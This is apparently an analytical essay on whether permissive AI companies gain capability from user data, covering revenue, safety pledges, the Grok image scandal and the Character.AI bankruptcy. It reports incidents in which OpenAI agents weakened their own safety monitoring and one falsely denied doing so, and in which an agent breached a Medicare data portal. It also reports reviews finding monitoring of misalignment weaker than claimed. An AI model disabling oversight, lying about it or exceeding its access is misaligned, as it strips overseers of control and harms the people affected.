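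Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) makes a better comparison because it uses the same app-store data for seven AI assistants. Up to December 2025, Claude had about 1/25 as many users as Gemini but made 61% more revenue from its mobile app. Google may not mind, since it can earn money from Gemini's users elsewhere.

If each doubling of user data cut a model's errors by 10%, the rough figure from the Chatbot Arena experiment, then Google, with 25 times as much data as Anthropic, would make 39% fewer of the errors that such data can fix. But Anthropic holds the record on Epoch AI's index. It also did best when Epoch AI's staff graded models by hand on tasks from their own work, with Fable 5.2 averaging about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The gain per doubling may be much smaller on such tasks, something else may outweigh it, or programmers' sessions with Claude may be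 worth much more than an equal number of casual chats.

Claude's audience has grown since Charles River Associates collected its data. In Epoch AI's three surveys of American adults in March and April 2026, Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise in use. But the increase barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and when several services are tested, one may pass by chance.

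Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that it rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. (Anthropic also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge.) OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, according to The Information, so Anthropic started well behind.

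Training on consumers' chats began during this growth, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the growth. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that 11,900 customers each spend over $100,000, and Anthropic says it doesn't train on business customers' data without permission. These customers bring in money for computing power but almost no training data, so a company that sells to businesses can grow quickly with a weak data flywheel.

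### When a refusal attracted customers

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, insisting on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon named the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign firms, and ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon at the end of February.

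The lost contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace. Uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped after OpenAI announced its deal, and paid subscriptions to Claude more than doubled in early 2026, according to Free Press Journal. Some of those subscribers probably approved of the refusal, but Anthropic had also released popular new tools in January. OpenAI soon added a ban on domestic surveillance to its agreement, so in this case public pressure moved the more permissive company towards Anthropic's position.

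Some of Anthropic's other limits have cost it more. It says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In military work, Anthropic is restrained only compared with its competitors. The Washington Post has linked Claude to the targeting of a girls' school in Iran that American forces hit in February, killing at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. The index's reviewers also criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

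### What permissiveness brought xAI

Around the start of 2026, people found they could post a photograph of someone on X and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit it to show that person undressed. The Future of Life Institute cites one count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

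xAI first blamed its users. On 15 January it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people into revealing clothes, but journalists found that the separate Grok app would still do it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and three teenagers sued. The EU later outlawed "nudification" apps altogether, a ban that began to apply in December 2026.

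None of this did xAI much visible commercial harm. It announced $20 billion of new funding in the same month. The US defence secretary said in January that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's network. The data company Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, Reuters reported. Musk owns X and promotes Grok there heavily, so the images may have had little to do with the rise.

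xAI probably gained little capability from the episode either. Millions of requests to undress people could teach a model to edit clothing, but not to write software or do research. When its owner, SpaceX, wanted to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, it bought Cursor. The company, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes, shows that a rich owner can carry a developer through a scandal. It isn't an example of permissiveness producing the best model.

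### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's companions were very popular with teenagers. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired back its founders. The two companies settled her case and four others in 2026. By then Character.AI had barred open-ended chats for under-18s, who included some of its keenest users.

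Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. That is about 3% of the company's peak valuation. The sale includes data from adult users but not from under-18s. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to any sale of users' chats.

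This is poor evidence that user data make a company hard to displace. Bankruptcy sales fetch low prices, and the buyer may face strict limits on using the chats, but a bidder who thought years of intimate conversations could produce an unbeatable chatbot should have offered more.

The lawsuits were only part of the cause. Character.AI had also lost its founders to Google in 2024, and general chatbots were getting better at playing characters. Other companies have faced similar accusations and kept growing. Parents have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT, and in two cases they allege that the company had removed safeguards. A father has sued Google over his son's suicide. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about child safety on its platforms, less than its average daily revenue. Liability seems to be much more dangerous for a small permissive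 developer than for a large one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The best evidence for the worry that competition punishes caution is that cautious companies have dropped some of their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

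Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation, saying that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments were moving slowly, and that some of the defences it had promised for later models might be impossible for one company to build. For example, it cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable states' hackers as "currently not possible". But Anthropic said its existing safeguards had come at a reasonable cost.

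Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked because, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote had long allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic has now moved from strict rules that it could relax if others were careless to looser rules that it will tighten if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

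Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would break. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures. Even so, the loss of the pledge particularly concerned them at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and something like that may already be happening. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival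 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company would still delay a model capable of automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
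- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither condition is likely to hold now. OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic, and the best open model is about three months behind. Under the second condition, a single careless competitor can also cancel the obligation for everyone else. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

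These changes fit the prediction that a constrained company will relax its rules before it loses anything. But Anthropic feared losing its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research. It did not mention losing user data.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's top rating doesn't mean that its safeguards are known to work. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter connected with chemical and biological weapons, which it hadn't noticed at the time.

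The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of that report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

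A company can therefore have strict written rules and still be permissive in practice without knowing it. The other companies might do no better under the same scrutiny. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead with its models, so outsiders had less to criticise.

### Does gradual deployment teach safety?

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models is a way to make them safe. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it reasoned roughly that a developer can't predict in a laboratory everything people will do with a model, so it should release weaker systems first, while mistakes do less harm, and use what it learns to make the next ones safer. OpenAI also said that gradual release gives society time to adapt, whereas a developer that keeps its systems secret until they are very powerful would have to get everything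 right at once.

If OpenAI is right, developers also learn to make models safer by deploying them, and the one that deploys first may end up with better safeguards. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument, because a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed came to light within three days of wide release.

OpenAI's argument justifies gradual release much better than wide release. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a trial of 3 million has a 95% chance. If the developer skips the trial and starts with 100 million tasks a day, the agent will fail about 100 times on the first day. Nearly all of those failures will harm somebody, and the developer will learn little from them after the first few. Anthropic also deployed gradually when it released Mythos to selected organisations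 before launching Fable 5 publicly, so a constrained developer can use OpenAI's argument too.

#### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about the breach until September.

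On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

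The company did learn something from these failures. But gradual deployment works only if the developer notices a failure, understands it and fixes it before giving the system to more people. An agent that weakens its monitoring and lies about it makes failures harder to notice, and a three-month delay in telling the victim gives little confidence that the company will understand and fix them in time.

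OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans. Dots can send email and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects. On 2 December, six weeks after admitting that it couldn't explain the monitoring failures, OpenAI opened Dots to people paying $20 a month. Dots may not have the same fault, but competition with Meta seems to have set the schedule. Meta says more than 10 million people set up accounts for its Muse agent within a month and a half.

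Safety lessons from deployment are also hard for one company to keep to itself. Once OpenAI publishes an incident, more constrained rivals can add a test for the same failure without having suffered it themselves. A permissive developer can prevent this by keeping the incident secret, but that leaves the public worse off.

### Capability from other sources

Computing power is one alternative to user data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can use much of that computing power for automatically checked tasks like the ones Cursor uses, which need no users.

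AI-assisted research may become an even more important source. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. The company's scaling policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a danger threshold. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

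Anthropic may be near the start of such an acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic kept secret most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also found that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

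AI-assisted research rewards different behaviour from the data flywheel. A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it to the public, so limits on release hardly slow this research down. Limits on what models may do inside the company would slow it down, as would a rule that people must review the models' work. If AI-assisted research becomes the main source of progress, permissiveness will benefit the developer that supervises its own models least, and outsiders will find lax supervision much harder to observe than an early product launch.

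### Why six companies can't settle the cause

The three companies with the highest safety scores also have the strongest public models. If safety and capability were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 10 among the five rated companies in the table and 1 in 84 among all nine in the index, so the pattern probably isn't luck.

This pattern doesn't mean that caution makes models better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can afford large safety teams because they have the money that comes with a leading model. They also have more reason to test for dangerous capabilities, because their models are more likely to have them. Three of the other companies in the index are Chinese and have had limited access to the best chips. A fourth, Mistral, is based in Europe, where capital is scarcer, and it scored lowest on safety despite the EU's strict rules.

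Several other differences between the companies are just as hard to control for. Google can put Gemini on billions of phones, and Meta can put its assistant into apps that people already use every day. Anthropic chose to concentrate on programming, where feedback is unusually clear and businesses pay well. OpenAI had a head start with the public. The companies also changed their rules during the period, so a single grade can't describe how constrained each was while building its current models.

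Anthropic's 2025 switch to training on chats by default could have been a cleaner test, because one company changed one constraint on a known date. Researchers would need to compare two versions of the same Claude model that differ only in whether they were trained on the new conversations. Anthropic could make that comparison but has not published one.
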